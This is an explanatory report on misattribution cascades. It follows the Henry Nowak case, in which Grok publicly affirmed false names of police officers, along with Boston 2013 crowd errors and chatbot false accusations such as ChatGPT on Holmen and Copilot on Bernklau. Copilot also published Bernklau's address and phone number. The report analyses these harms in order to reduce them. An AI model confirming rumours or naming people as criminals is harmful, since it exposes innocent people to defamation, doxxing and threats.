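# When AI systems wrongly accuse people: how false accusations spread and lead to vigilante harm

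## What a misattribution cascade is, with one case followed from start to finish

Misattribution means blaming a real person for an act they did not commit, or for something on another person's record. It becomes a misattribution cascade when people or machines repeat the accusation, each relying on earlier repetitions without adding new evidence. A reader who sees the claim from ten accounts may think it is well supported, even though all ten may trace back to one mistaken post. In the worst cases, strangers then find the accused person and threaten them.

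AI systems contribute to these cascades through accusing outputs, meaning any AI text, image, alert or label that presents an identifiable person as a wrongdoer. A chatbot may name somebody as a criminal in reply to a question, and an image tool may attach a name to the wrong face. Crowds also accuse the wrong people without AI. Fortune (2025) described death threats against a 15-year-old whose photograph New York police had wrongly circulated after a shooting, and Fortune (2023) reported a young man's lawsuit against Elon Musk for amplifying a false identification on X, which Musk owns. A British case from June 2026 partly shows what AI adds to this problem, because reporters covered it closely within days and one of the falsely accused people spoke publicly.

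### The Henry Nowak case

Late on 3 December 2025, in the English city of Southampton, 23-year-old Vickrum Digwa stabbed Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student, and told the police who came that Nowak had racially abused him. The officers took Digwa's word for it. They handcuffed Nowak, who told them about his wounds and said that he could not breathe, and one of them replied that he did not think Nowak had been stabbed. Nowak died soon after midnight. (The affair therefore began with a false accusation of the oldest kind, made face to face and believed.)

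On 1 June 2026 a judge jailed Digwa for life, with a minimum term of 21 years. That night the local force, Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary, released body-worn camera footage of the arrest. The force did not name the officers, whose conduct the police watchdog was still investigating. Some people who watched the disturbing footage tried to identify them.

They found an old photograph of two Hampshire officers, a woman and a man. According to *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online*, a check by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, the picture seems to come from articles by the Hampshire Police Federation, a staff association, about the pair's nomination for a national bravery award. Neither had anything to do with the arrest. The woman, Christi Hill, had left the force in April 2024, some twenty months before Nowak died. It is still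 unclear why anyone chose this picture, and the reporter who interviewed Hill for Metro's *‘I was called a murderer and predator over Henry Nowak’s death’* (2026) could give no reason.

Posts on X, Facebook and Instagram presented the two as the officers in the footage. In an interview with Full Fact, *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’*, Hill recalled seeing one or two derogatory comments at first and not being much bothered. "The onslaught of thousands of people" came four or five hours later. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews, in *Police officers in hiding and false images*, that some false posts passed a million views and that versions ran in several languages. Somebody had also doctored a frame of the footage to give an officer's hand claw-like nails, and people linked that picture to Hill as well.

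X users could ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, which answers in public replies, and it affirmed the claim. One of its posts, which X users can apparently no longer see, cited "public reports and identifications", named Hill and a second officer, and described a third as unidentified. V2 Radio's *Ex-police officer falsely identified by Grok in Henry Nowak arrest* (2026), a Sky News story, preserved the wording. Describing the third officer as unidentified makes the two names look carefully checked.

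Musk joined in too. Baggs, Maitlis and Sopel report in *How Elon Musk doxxed an innocent man to ‘create havoc’* that he asked on X about the wrongly named man, "When is this scumbag going to prison?" They put his following at 240 million and give no date for the post.

The government's statement to Parliament began at 13:40 on 2 June, less than a day after the footage came out, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026). In *Home Secretary response to Henry Nowak case*, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs that a police officer unrelated to the case had received death threats and had relocated to protect himself and his family. The police federation condemned calls for "vigilante justice", and Partridge (2026), in *Police officer receives death threats after being wrongly identified*, reported that people had published the home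 addresses of officers who had no part in the arrest.

Hill posted a denial on LinkedIn on 3 June. That evening she told the broadcaster GB News about death threats and strangers trying to find her family. *'Absolute onslaught!' Misidentified police officer in Henry Nowak case* (Tomlinson, 2026) reported the interview the next morning. Police moved her to a safe house and, according to Metro, did the same for her former colleague, who is very probably the officer Mahmood had mentioned.

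Correction came slowly and from several sources. Hill had asked the force to use her name and photograph and to state plainly that she was not there, but she told GB News that she had "had nothing in return". In its public statement, the force deplored people "sharing names that are simply not true" but did not list the names. The federation eventually confirmed to Full Fact that neither of the two was involved. Grok has since generated text acknowledging the error, which has some value, though it comes from the same system that made the accusation. Full Fact also sent questions to the company behind X and got no reply.

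### Did the posts or the chatbot come first?

The false posts almost certainly came before Grok's claim, though the evidence is limited. Hill wrote on LinkedIn that her name and image were being circulated on social media "and now by AI platforms such as Grok". Tomlinson traces the first attention to the bravery-award picture, and Metro reports that Grok picked up a claim that accounts on X were already making. Grok's use of the word "identifications" fits this order, because it might well have described the false posts that way if it had searched X and found them. But the wording isn't proof, since language models can also refer to reports that don't exist.

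This evidence is limited because most of it comes from Hill, who could see only what reached her, and none of the accounts compares time-stamped posts with Grok's first reply. The male officer's relocation is weak evidence that the threats against him did not depend on a chatbot. He had already moved by 13:40 on 2 June, and Hill was describing Grok's part as a new development on 3 June, though the inference holds only if her impression was right.

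Grok therefore repeated the false names, but it differed from other accounts that did so because people ask it whether claims are true. Hill told Full Fact that she worried about people using it as a "fact-checking tool". Users who doubted the rumour and asked Grok about it got the rumour back as an answer. It is not known how many people believed or shared the claim for that reason. Metro says Grok pushed the misinformation out of anyone's control, but it doesn't count Grok's posts or the people who saw them, and false posts by ordinary users had already reached a very large audience.

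### The five links

A misattribution cascade is a chain of events. A person or an AI system wrongly names someone, the name spreads without its original context, someone attaches personal details to it, strangers act on it, and eventually someone issues a correction. Because different people act at each step and need different things, a measure that stops one of them may not stop the others.

A chatbot usually produces a name because someone sincerely wants to know who the officers were and has no wish to hurt anyone innocent. The answer can be wrong because of invention, or hallucination, in which a language model produces a false statement that no source makes. It can also be wrong because of an identity mix-up, in which the model combines facts about two people because they share a name, a face or a page. Or the fault can lie in retrieval, the chatbot's search of the web or a platform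 for text on which to base its answer. If the search finds only rumours, the model has nothing better to work from. Grok's error looks most like this kind of retrieval failure.

Someone can also plant a false name where a crowd or a chatbot's search will find it. This takes a few accounts and an event that has made people angry. The reporting on the Nowak case doesn't show that anyone did this, but once strangers have copied a false name, it is hard to tell whether it began as a mistake or a lie. The safeguard at this point is abstention, which means the system declines to name anyone when the evidence is too weak. The evidence in this case was very weak, since the police had published no names and one of the two people had left the force long before the killing. At this stage, the only harm to the victim is that one or a few readers believe something false about them.

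The amplifier comes next, and needs an audience and a claim short enough to share on its own. Loss of context is the removal of the question, the caveats and the source when someone copies or screenshots an answer. Something similar had already happened to the photograph, which had been separated from the story about bravery that explained it. How far a claim then spreads depends heavily on the sharing ratio, R, the average number of new shares that each share of a post produces. Suppose ten accounts post a false name. If R stays at 0.5, those ten shares lead to five more, then to two or three, and the total settles at about 20. At 0.9 it settles at about 100. (For any R below 1, N initial shares lead to N/(1 − R) in total.) If R is above 1, each round of shares is larger than the last until few people are left who haven't seen the claim.

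Hill remembers a few comments turning into thousands within hours, which suggests that R was above 1 for a while or that a very large account spread the accusation. A post to 240 million followers adds a huge number of new starting points. A chatbot's confirmation might instead raise R itself by convincing people who would otherwise have held back. This is a guess, and the Nowak reporting contains no test of it. The victim loses control of their own name. Hill said that at times anyone who typed in hers would find that she was "a murderer, a predator".

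The exposer makes a person easier to find by doxxing them, which means publishing their private identifying details, such as a home address, without consent. An exposer needs a name or a face and some trace of the person's life that a stranger can look up, and may never send a threat. Baggs and colleagues apply the word to Musk, which stretches it, because by their own account he commented on a man whose name and picture were already circulating, which is amplification. The people who published officers' home addresses were doxxing in the strict sense. The officers and everyone who lived with them lost the safety of their homes.

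Doxxing does the most damage to private people, meaning those with no public role that would make their conduct a matter of general interest. Hill was a private person by 2026. A serving police officer is a harder case, because the public has a fair interest in how police make arrests, though not in where an officer's children live.

Digital vigilantism is the punishment of a person by members of the public who organise online, with loose coordination or none. Each attacker needs a way of reaching the target and a belief that the target deserves it. A threatening message takes only a few seconds to write, so one target can face a great many attackers, and Hill's account is of thousands of people. She and her former colleague lost their homes for a time, and probably their peace of mind for longer. None of the reports describes a physical attack on either of them. Protesters in Southampton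 injured 11 officers with bricks and chairs, according to Metro, but they were protesting about the real arrest, so it would be wrong to attribute those injuries to the false names.

Correction is the last step in the chain because it usually comes last, though it could happen at any point. Those who can attempt it include the victim, the victim's employer, fact-checkers, the platform and the company that runs the chatbot. To succeed, they need both authority on the facts and the attention of the people who saw the accusation. Hill knew the truth better than anyone, but she had no special authority because a guilty person would also deny the accusation. The police force had the employment records and the duty roster for that night, but it gave only a general warning that some names were false, so readers could still assume that the names they had seen were correct. While the force deliberated,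 Hill had to clear her own name, and each interview linked her to the story again. By 5 June she agreed with Metro's interviewer that the police "had missed the boat".

### Three wrongs that people run together

Hill was falsely accused, and proof that she was not there is enough to clear her. The officers who were there did handcuff a dying man, on film. The watchdog must judge how far they were to blame, and Mahmood told MPs she understood it meant to report within three months. In the meantime, the chief constable has taken them off frontline duties, according to V2 Radio. If strangers had correctly identified these officers and published their addresses, the accusation would have been true, but the punishment would still have been lawless and out of all proportion. Mahmood's condemnation covered them as well, since she called threats against any police officer "utterly unacceptable".

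Better accuracy would have protected Hill but not the real officers. A chatbot that named them correctly on the night of 1 June might have sent the crowd to their homes. Developers and regulators therefore first have to consider whether a chatbot should name individuals to an angry public at all while an official investigation is open. There is a case for doing so in some circumstances, because police forces sometimes protect their own, and outsiders with a video have at times forced an inquiry that officials did not want. But that argument supports publishing what an officer did much more strongly than it supports publishing the officer's name and location.

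The remaining kind of wrong involves no crowd. For example, a landlord might ask a chatbot about a prospective tenant, and the model might invent a criminal conviction. Only the landlord reads the answer, but the tenant loses the flat and is never told why. The answer may well be defamatory (when the law makes a developer liable for it is a separate matter), but this is not a cascade, because nobody has shared the accusation. Remedies that limit sharing would therefore not help. Preventing the harm would require changing what the model produces or what the landlord does with it.

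Such an answer can turn into a cascade once its reader shares a screenshot. Most chatbots answer privately, so someone has to decide to make the answer public. Grok's replies on X are public posts from the start, so anyone can share them.

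## How crowds named the wrong people before chatbots

People mistook Christi Hill for an officer in the Southampton footage without a chatbot's help, and crowds were making that kind of mistake long before chatbots existed. The best-documented case followed the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. Researchers collected millions of tweets that week, and journalists later interviewed the family of the main person falsely accused, so we can trace the spread of the false name almost hour by hour.

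### Boston, April 2013

Two bombs exploded near the marathon's finish line on the afternoon of 15 April, killing three people and injuring more than 260. The Boston police asked the public for footage and received more than 133,000 photos and videos, according to Boston Magazine's *How the Marathon Bombings Kickstarted the Crowdsourcing of Crime Investigation*. Many other pictures were already public, and users of Reddit, a website of discussion forums run by volunteer moderators, began to search them on their own. They set up a forum, r/findbostonbombers, just for this.

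*Armchair Detectives and the Social Construction of Falsehoods* (Pantumsinchai, 2017), a sociology dissertation that analyses about 3,600 Reddit comments, reprints the forum's rules. They banned vigilantism and personal information, discouraged members from spreading images elsewhere, and reminded them that most or all of the "suspects" were probably innocent. Users broke these rules repeatedly as the week went on. The task itself was part of the problem, because nobody yet knew what the bombers looked like. Users looked for suspicious people with bags at an event where a great many people had brought one.

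Two of the people they noticed were Salaheddin Barhoum, then 16, and Yassine Zaimi, 24, who belonged to the same running club and had brought their kit, hoping to join the race. On 17 April alone, Barhoum received more than 200 messages, including one that asked how he could have done it. ABA Journal's *NY Post settles defamation suit over 'Bag Men' headline* reports that both went to the police, who interviewed them and told them they were not suspects. Hours later, the New York Post put their photograph on its front page under the words "Bag Men" and, below that, a line saying federal investigators were seeking them.

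In CBS News' *Teen stunned at portrayal as Boston bombing suspect*, the Post's editor defended the story, saying that law enforcement agencies had received an email with the picture asking for information about the men, and that the paper had not called them suspects. The second claim was strictly true, but few people who saw the page would have read it that way. Barhoum said he was scared to go to school, and his father stayed away from his job as a baker. The two men in the picture sued. Courthouse News reported that the judge let their libel claim proceed because a reasonable reader could take the page to imply that they were the bombers. She dismissed their privacy claim because the photographs showed them at a public event. The parties settled in 2014 on undisclosed terms.

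At about 5 p.m. on 18 April the FBI released grainy images of the two real suspects. Some users mistook one of them for Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University in nearby Providence, who had been missing since 16 March. His family had set up a Facebook page to find him, which gave strangers plenty of photographs to compare. Accounts differ on who first linked him to the images. Kang (2013), in *Should Reddit Be Blamed for the Spreading of a Smear?*, written for the New York Times Magazine after a visit to the family, reports that a Reddit user posted the two faces side by side within minutes. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, give more weight to a tweet at 7:39 p.m. by a former classmate who saw a likeness.

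A likeness is very weak evidence when a crowd has searched widely for it. Suppose one young man in 5,000 looks enough like a blurred photograph to convince a stranger. Half a million young men would then include about 100 innocent look-alikes, so a match would have roughly a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the right man. Searching through more people lowers that chance further. Tripathi's disappearance seemed to add to the evidence, although it had happened a month before the bombing and had no known connection with it.

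Angry messages began reaching the family's page by 8 p.m., and an ABC News reporter soon called Tripathi's brother. The family phoned their contact at the FBI, who assured them that nobody in the Providence office believed Sunil was the suspect. Only the family heard this reliable denial that evening. They had set up the page because missing people sometimes search for their own names on library computers, and they wanted him to find loving messages there. Now afraid of what he would find, they took the page down between 10 and 11 p.m.

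Several journalists who were following the rumour then took the removal as a sign of guilt. The family, they reasoned, must have recognised him.

At 2:43 a.m. a Twitter user posted that Boston police had named two suspects over their radio, one of them Tripathi. GBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013) found no record of the police mentioning his name. The other name seems to have come from a mishearing, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015). An officer had spelled out a surname unrelated to the bombing, beginning "M as in Mike", and somebody had taken Mike for a first name.

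Seven minutes after that tweet, a television journalist in Hartford repeated the claim, and more than 1,000 accounts retweeted it within minutes. A BuzzFeed reporter with 81,000 followers also passed it on and added that Reddit had been right about the missing student. The reporter treated Reddit and the scanner as two sources that agreed, but there was very probably only one, because Tripathi's name had been circulating for hours and the scanner could not have supplied it.

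Tripathi's sister received 58 calls from the media between 3 and about 4 a.m. Their mother wanted to answer each one in case it was Sunil. NBC reported at 5:16 that he was not a suspect, and at about 6:45 the Associated Press named the actual suspect, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. By then, according to a passage from Kang quoted in Philadelphia Magazine's *Times Examines How Reddit Smeared Missing Philly Student as Boston Bomber*, the family had received hundreds of threatening and anti-Islamic messages, although they are not Muslim. When a colleague of his father called a homeless shelter to ask whether Sunil had been there, the shelter replied that it did not aid terrorists. Sunil's body was found on 23 April, and he had died on the day he went missing.

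Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, had apologised publicly the day before. The site already banned posting personal information, and *Reddit: Sorry for Shoving Missing Student Into Boston 'Witch Hunt'* (Rivas, 2013) quotes Martin's explanation that the rule existed because attempts to identify people often targeted innocent ones. Reddit had hoped the search for the bombers would turn out differently, but Martin wrote, "We were wrong." The moderators of r/findbostonbombers closed it, but this would not have protected Tripathi. Martin told BuzzFeed News, in *Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"*, that the main thread naming him was in a different forum.

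Reddit seems to have changed how it enforced its rule against posting personal information more than the rule itself. After a gunman attacked the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013, users opened a forum to find the "shooters". Chang (2013), in *Reddit Banned 'Find Navy Yard Shooters' Group*, reported that the company shut the forum down about an hour later and denied that Boston was the reason. According to Gross (2013), *Reddit shuts down community seeking Navy Yard shooter*, the company said it did so because the forum encouraged people to post personal information.

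### What researchers counted

From a few hours after the attack until 21 April, Starbird and colleagues collected tweets containing any of the words boston, bomb, explosion, marathon or blast, about 10.6 million tweets from 4.7 million accounts. They used keywords to find tweets about three rumours that turned out to be false. They read every distinct tweet about these rumours, labelled it as misinformation, correction or other, and applied the same label to all its copies.

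| Rumour | Tweets found | Misinformation | Corrections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A girl of eight died while running the marathon | 93,353 | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US government agents or contractors were behind the bombing | 4,525 | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| Sunil Tripathi was one of the bombers | 29,416 | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

An earlier study of the 2010 earthquake in Chile had found about one correction for each false tweet, which raised hopes that crowds correct themselves. In Boston the crowd did correct itself, but late and much more quietly. The Tripathi ratio looks the best of the three, but it overstates how well the crowd corrected itself, because many of the corrections came after the police had named the real suspects and people were discussing the lessons. The ratio must have been worse during the night itself.

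From 8 p.m. to 2 a.m., when the case against Tripathi rested on his looks and the fact that he was missing, people posted only one to three tweets a minute linking him to the bombing. Between 2:40 and 3 a.m., when the scanner claim appeared, the rate jumped from 40 false tweets in ten minutes to 4,690. False confirmation from an apparent authority seems to have made people share a rumour they had mostly been ignoring. This gives some support to the idea that Grok's confirmation of the false names could have raised the sharing ratio in the Nowak case. But journalists with large audiences joined in during the same few minutes, and the two effects can't be separated using the counts. Corrections had begun to overtake the rumour before officials named the suspects at dawn, which all but ended it within hours.

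The counts are incomplete. Twitter capped the collection at 50 tweets a second, the collection broke down at times, and it usually would have missed tweets about Tripathi that used none of the five words. The counts also don't measure how many people saw or believed the tweets.

Nhan, Huey and Broll (2017), in *Digilantism*, sorted the comments that Reddit users had voted to the top of each thread by theme, concentrating on those about the investigation. Some posters had expertise. Nhan recalled in TCU Magazine's *Crowdsourcing Can Lead to Solving Crimes with Police* that a user with a military background explained how someone could make such bombs by hand, and that others recognised the type of rubber in a triggering mechanism or details of a suspect's hat. The researchers concluded that the users neither solved the case nor gave the police significant help, but that the public could still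 have a useful role.

The paper's evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the crowd was good at identifying objects and bad at identifying people. If someone misidentifies a piece of rubber, another expert can correct them and nobody gets hurt, but posting the wrong person's name harms them immediately. Top-voted comments are a biased sample, since they are the ones other users liked. In a class summary of the paper, Leanna, a student at Virginia Tech, points out that it counts 16 apparent experts but doesn't give the number of people who posted.

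### Other ways to reach the wrong person

In August 2017, online sleuths wrongly identified Kyle Quinn, an engineering researcher at the University of Arkansas, as one of the white nationalists who marched with torches in Charlottesville, Virginia. A photograph showed a marcher in an "Arkansas Engineering" T-shirt, so they looked for a bearded man connected with that department and found Quinn, who had been more than a thousand miles away. The New York Times reported that strangers demanded his dismissal and posted his home address, and that he and his wife spent the weekend at a colleague's house. The T-shirt left thousands of possible matches, but the sleuths compared the marcher with the few whose photographs were easy to find.

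In May 2020, a video of a woman refusing to wear a mask at a market in Singapore spread online. Users decided that she was Tuhina Singh, the chief executive of a local financial technology company, and circulated Singh's contact details along with abuse. Her employer issued a denial, and the police arrested another woman. Singh was easy to accuse because she had a professional profile online, and searches turn up people with public profiles whether or not they did anything.

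The false accusation against Benjamin Cohen was probably deliberate, at least at first. After a man stabbed six people to death at Bondi Junction in Sydney in April 2024, and before the police had named him, accounts on X spread the name and picture of Cohen, a 20-year-old Jewish student who had nothing to do with it. Some of those accounts had an obvious anti-Jewish purpose. The next morning Seven, a national television network, named Cohen on air as the killer. It later apologised and reached a settlement with him. As in Boston, professional journalists made a social media rumour more believable by repeating it. An invented name also spread after the Southport stabbings in England that July.

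In May 2021 Citizen, a phone app that alerts people to nearby crimes, showed users in Los Angeles the name and photograph of a homeless man and offered $30,000 for information leading to his arrest on suspicion of starting a wildfire. The authorities questioned him, found no grounds to hold him and arrested someone else. Motherboard, a technology news site, later published internal messages in which Citizen's chief executive, Andrew Frame, urged staff to find the man. Citizen could send an alert to a whole city without anyone sharing it, so a low sharing ratio would not have protected him.

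Crowds have done worse than any of this, as the lynchings in India that followed child-kidnapping rumours on WhatsApp show.

### Why the Sedition Hunters did better

After rioters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, tens of thousands of Twitter users began working together as Sedition Hunters to identify them. Venkatagiri, Mohanty and colleagues studied the group nine months later in *Sedition Hunters* (2021). Members combined several pictures of each suspect into one image, identified clothing and equipment, and tracked cases in shared spreadsheets. They gave each unidentified suspect a nickname, such as "FlagGaiterCopHater", which one Justice Department arrest warrant used 13 times. Another warrant credited the group with a tip about the possible identity of a man in an FBI photograph. According to the case study, the group contributed directly to numerous arrests.

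It also made mistakes like those in Boston. Members wrongly identified a suspect in a hat marked "CFD" as a retired Chicago firefighter who looked similar. After several such errors, several prominent accounts told everyone to stop naming suspects in public and to send identifications to the FBI.

Withholding names was probably the change that mattered most. A nickname lets many people work on the same face without directing anger at anyone in particular, though people who know the person can still recognize the photograph. The idea was also available during the Boston manhunt, when Marcus DiPaola, a photojournalist covering it, posted advice on Reddit that listed publishing suspects' names as unethical. r/findbostonbombers also banned personal information, so a written rule was clearly not enough. The Sedition Hunters' rule against naming people came from accounts that members already followed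 and appeared on the images they were sharing.

Handing the names to the police let officers check them against other evidence without making mistakes public. But a mistaken tip may still bring agents to an innocent person's door, and outsiders will never hear of it. The case study doesn't count wrong tips or test whether group members reduced errors by checking each other's work. No one knows how many false accusations the ban prevented.

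More time also helped the Sedition Hunters. They were still at work after nine months, while the Boston crowd had less than 14 hours between the FBI's release of the photographs and the announcement of the suspects' names. Sedition Hunters could wait for a second photograph and have a colleague look at the first one again.

Apart from their rules, the Sedition Hunters had an easier task. Most people in the footage from inside the Capitol were visibly taking part in the riot, so the only question was who they were. In Boston the crowd also had to decide which of thousands of people at the scene had done something wrong, and it got that wrong with Barhoum and Zaimi. The Sedition Hunters' methods might work much less well on a crime that nobody filmed.

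Professional investigators have set out some of these precautions in the Berkeley Protocol, a guide to investigations that use public online material. The UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published it in 2020, and its principles include accountability, competency and accuracy. Dannhauser (2024), in *Protecting the Innocent*, notes that it covers people working for organisations, but not the volunteers they recruit or individuals acting alone. She examines how three organisations with more careful practices use crowds, including Europol, the EU's police agency, and argues for extending the protocol to organisations that ask the public for help. She concludes that eliminating the risk from individuals acting alone would be nearly impossible. This is a serious limit because the people who named Tripathi, Quinn and Hill all belonged to that group.

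A shooting at Brown University in December 2025 allows a fairly direct comparison between online crowds. *How the ‘Reddit Detective Agency’ and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* (O'Brien, 2025) describes how users of X and other platforms wrongly accused a current student because of his ethnicity, his supposed politics and his resemblance to a man in a police video. He received "non-stop death threats". On Reddit's Providence forum, a local man wrote that police should look into a Nissan with Florida plates. Other users urged him to contact the FBI, and his information let the police trace the car through number-plate cameras to the actual suspect. The forum's chief moderator remembered Boston and was determined to prevent a witch-hunt. Moderation doesn't fully explain the better outcome, because the tipster had first-hand knowledge, but he had also described a car and left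 the police to name a suspect.

### What an AI system could copy, speed up or remove

An AI system that searches the web could make the same mistake of counting repetitions as evidence. Of the tweets about Tripathi that Starbird and colleagues labelled as either misinformation or correction, 84 per cent were misinformation. A chatbot that had searched Twitter at 3 a.m. and gone by the majority would have wrongly named him as a bomber. Such a system could also choose suspects the same way, since people with public profiles are the easiest to find, and it might well treat a deleted page as suspicious if the posts it retrieves describe it that way.

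Speed matters because nearly every correction in these cases took a few hours. The FBI knew by late evening that its Providence office did not suspect Tripathi, and Barhoum and Zaimi had cleared themselves with the police before the Post appeared. Software can compare a face with millions of others long before anyone checks with investigators. AI tools can also add errors. Some Sedition Hunters used one to sharpen a photograph, and marks it had added led them to conclude that a suspect had taped over the logo on his hat.

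Software should be able to remove some of the errors. A system could trace thousands of posts back to the one they copied, and report that they amount to a single unsupported claim. Maddock, Starbird and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*, used the variety of wording and of linked websites to describe how Boston rumours spread, and similar measures might expose mere copying. A system could also have checked the police scanner recording for Tripathi's name, though it would have needed to transcribe "M as in Mike" correctly. No journalist who repeated the claim seems to have checked the recording first.

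## How a language model comes to accuse the wrong person

Grok repeated a crowd's mistaken identifications, but a chatbot can also accuse someone whom nobody has accused before. Reporters have documented chatbots inventing accusations, confusing one person with another, repeating rumours they retrieved, and making up details to fit a question that assumes guilt. Image tools have further faults, such as altering a face or matching it to the wrong name. A chatbot that must base every claim on a web page will invent less, but it may still repeat rumours published online.

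### Inventing a crime

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, who he was. According to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, the reply described him as someone who had "gained attention due to a tragic event", the death of two young sons in a pond near their home in Trondheim. The reply also said that Holmen had murdered the boys, tried to kill a third son and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by noyb, the Austrian privacy group that took his case to Norway's data protection authority. None of this happened, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb searched newspaper archives for a real crime behind the story and found nothing, as Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child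 murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reported. ChatGPT therefore more likely invented the story than confused Holmen with another man.

Developers first train a language model to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the model would produce falsehoods even if every one of those documents were true, because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the regularities of spelling from examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday that way. If the training text never gives a man's birthday, all 365 dates fit equally well, and 364 of them are wrong.

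Their proof compares producing statements with a simpler task, which is sorting a half-and-half mixture of true and false ones. They use the model itself as the sorter, counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then show that, for any model after pretraining:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

For birthdays the ratio in brackets is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. If the model has no information about a fact, sorting is no better than a coin toss, so the sorting error is a half and nearly every answer the model does give is wrong.

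To estimate how many such facts there are, Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's. If 20 per cent of the items in a large sample appear exactly once, about 20 per cent of the items drawn next will not be in the sample. So if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts corrections that shrink as the number of birthday statements grows. With 100 million statements, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 per cent, but with one million it is under 8 per cent.

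An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), gives a similar bound for statements a model makes without being asked a question. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this bound can become uninformative when the training data is large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it. This probably matters little for false biographies, because the number of plausible but untrue stories about a private person is practically unlimited.

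Kalai and colleagues point out that Albert Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while most people's might appear only once, in an obituary. Private people are therefore the ones a model is most likely to lack facts about. OpenAI's own measurements fit this. Its chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, published with GPT-5 in August 2025, covers seven models that wrote long answers without searching the web. All seven did worst on biographies, with error rates from 3.7 to 37.7 per cent, compared with 0.8 to 5.9 per cent on general concepts. The people in that test all had Wikipedia pages, so the rates for someone like Holmen may well be higher.

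The theorem explains why a model makes false statements about people, but not why it would call one of them a murderer. ChatGPT could just as baselessly have called Holmen a retired footballer. One possible reason is that text explaining who someone is usually concerns people in the news, and when private people make the news, it is often because of a crime or an accident. The prison sentence in the reply fits this idea, since 21 years is the ordinary maximum in Norway and a typical story about a Norwegian child murderer would include it. The true details in the reply are harder to explain, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out. Holmen had typed his question among a string of other prompts, so he may have supplied some of these details himself without noticing, but this is a guess.

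Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors are inevitable only for base models. Developers can train a model further so that it abstains when it is unsure, but the tests they use to compare models discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined give "I don't know" no credit, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

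Under the same formula, requiring 99.9 per cent confidence before calling someone a murderer would mean a penalty of 999 points for a wrong accusation. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to match every penalty to the real harm, because harm depends on the question, the product and its users. Their objection is fair in general, but an accusation that links a named person to a serious crime is easier to recognise in advance than most harms.

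### The right crime and the wrong person

noyb reports that ChatGPT now searches the web when users ask who someone is, and that it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. Searching does seem to help a lot. In a companion chart, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the error rates on biographies run from 1.0 to 5.7 per cent. But a search also brings in true accounts of other people's crimes, and the model has to work out whom they are about.

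In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax in Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after someone there saw an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results. It attributed to him convictions for sexual assault, internet luring and other offences, and listed him as being on Canada's sex offender registry. The material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* reports that the man was from Newfoundland. Google and the First Nation apologised. MacIsaac sued Google but ended the case in July 2026, according to 105.9 The Region (2026).

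A shared surname is very weak evidence, as a physical resemblance was in Boston. A careful person would have looked for another matching detail, such as an age, a town or a profession. The summary mixed up a famous musician and a convicted offender, and none of the reporting suggests that anything but the name connected them.

A model can also have the right person and the right event but confuse who did what. Martin Bernklau spent years reporting on trials in south-west Germany. When someone asked Microsoft's Copilot about him, the chatbot described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. Heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that these were defendants in cases he had covered. The output expressed regret that a man "with such a criminal past" had a family, and then gave his address and telephone number.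 The accusations disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but returned a few days later.

The system probably accused Bernklau because his name appeared alongside the crimes he reported on. Each defendant appears in the coverage of one trial, but the reporter's name appears in the coverage of them all. German newspapers also often withhold defendants' surnames, so the reporter's may be the only full name in the article. A system that relies heavily on which names and words occur together would then link the crimes more strongly to Bernklau than to the people who committed them.

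In 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT was calling him a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal, according to a Reuters story that ThePrint carried. The output also falsely claimed that he had been in prison. Hood had worked for the company involved, a subsidiary of the Reserve Bank of Australia, and had reported the bribes to the authorities. Wilding (2024) adds that a court had commended his courage, and that a later version of ChatGPT no longer produced the error. Hood took the first steps towards suing OpenAI but decided not to go ahead. Whistleblowers are especially likely to be wrongly accused in this way because nearly everything written about them also describes the crime. Judges, lawyers, witnesses and victims have the same problem.

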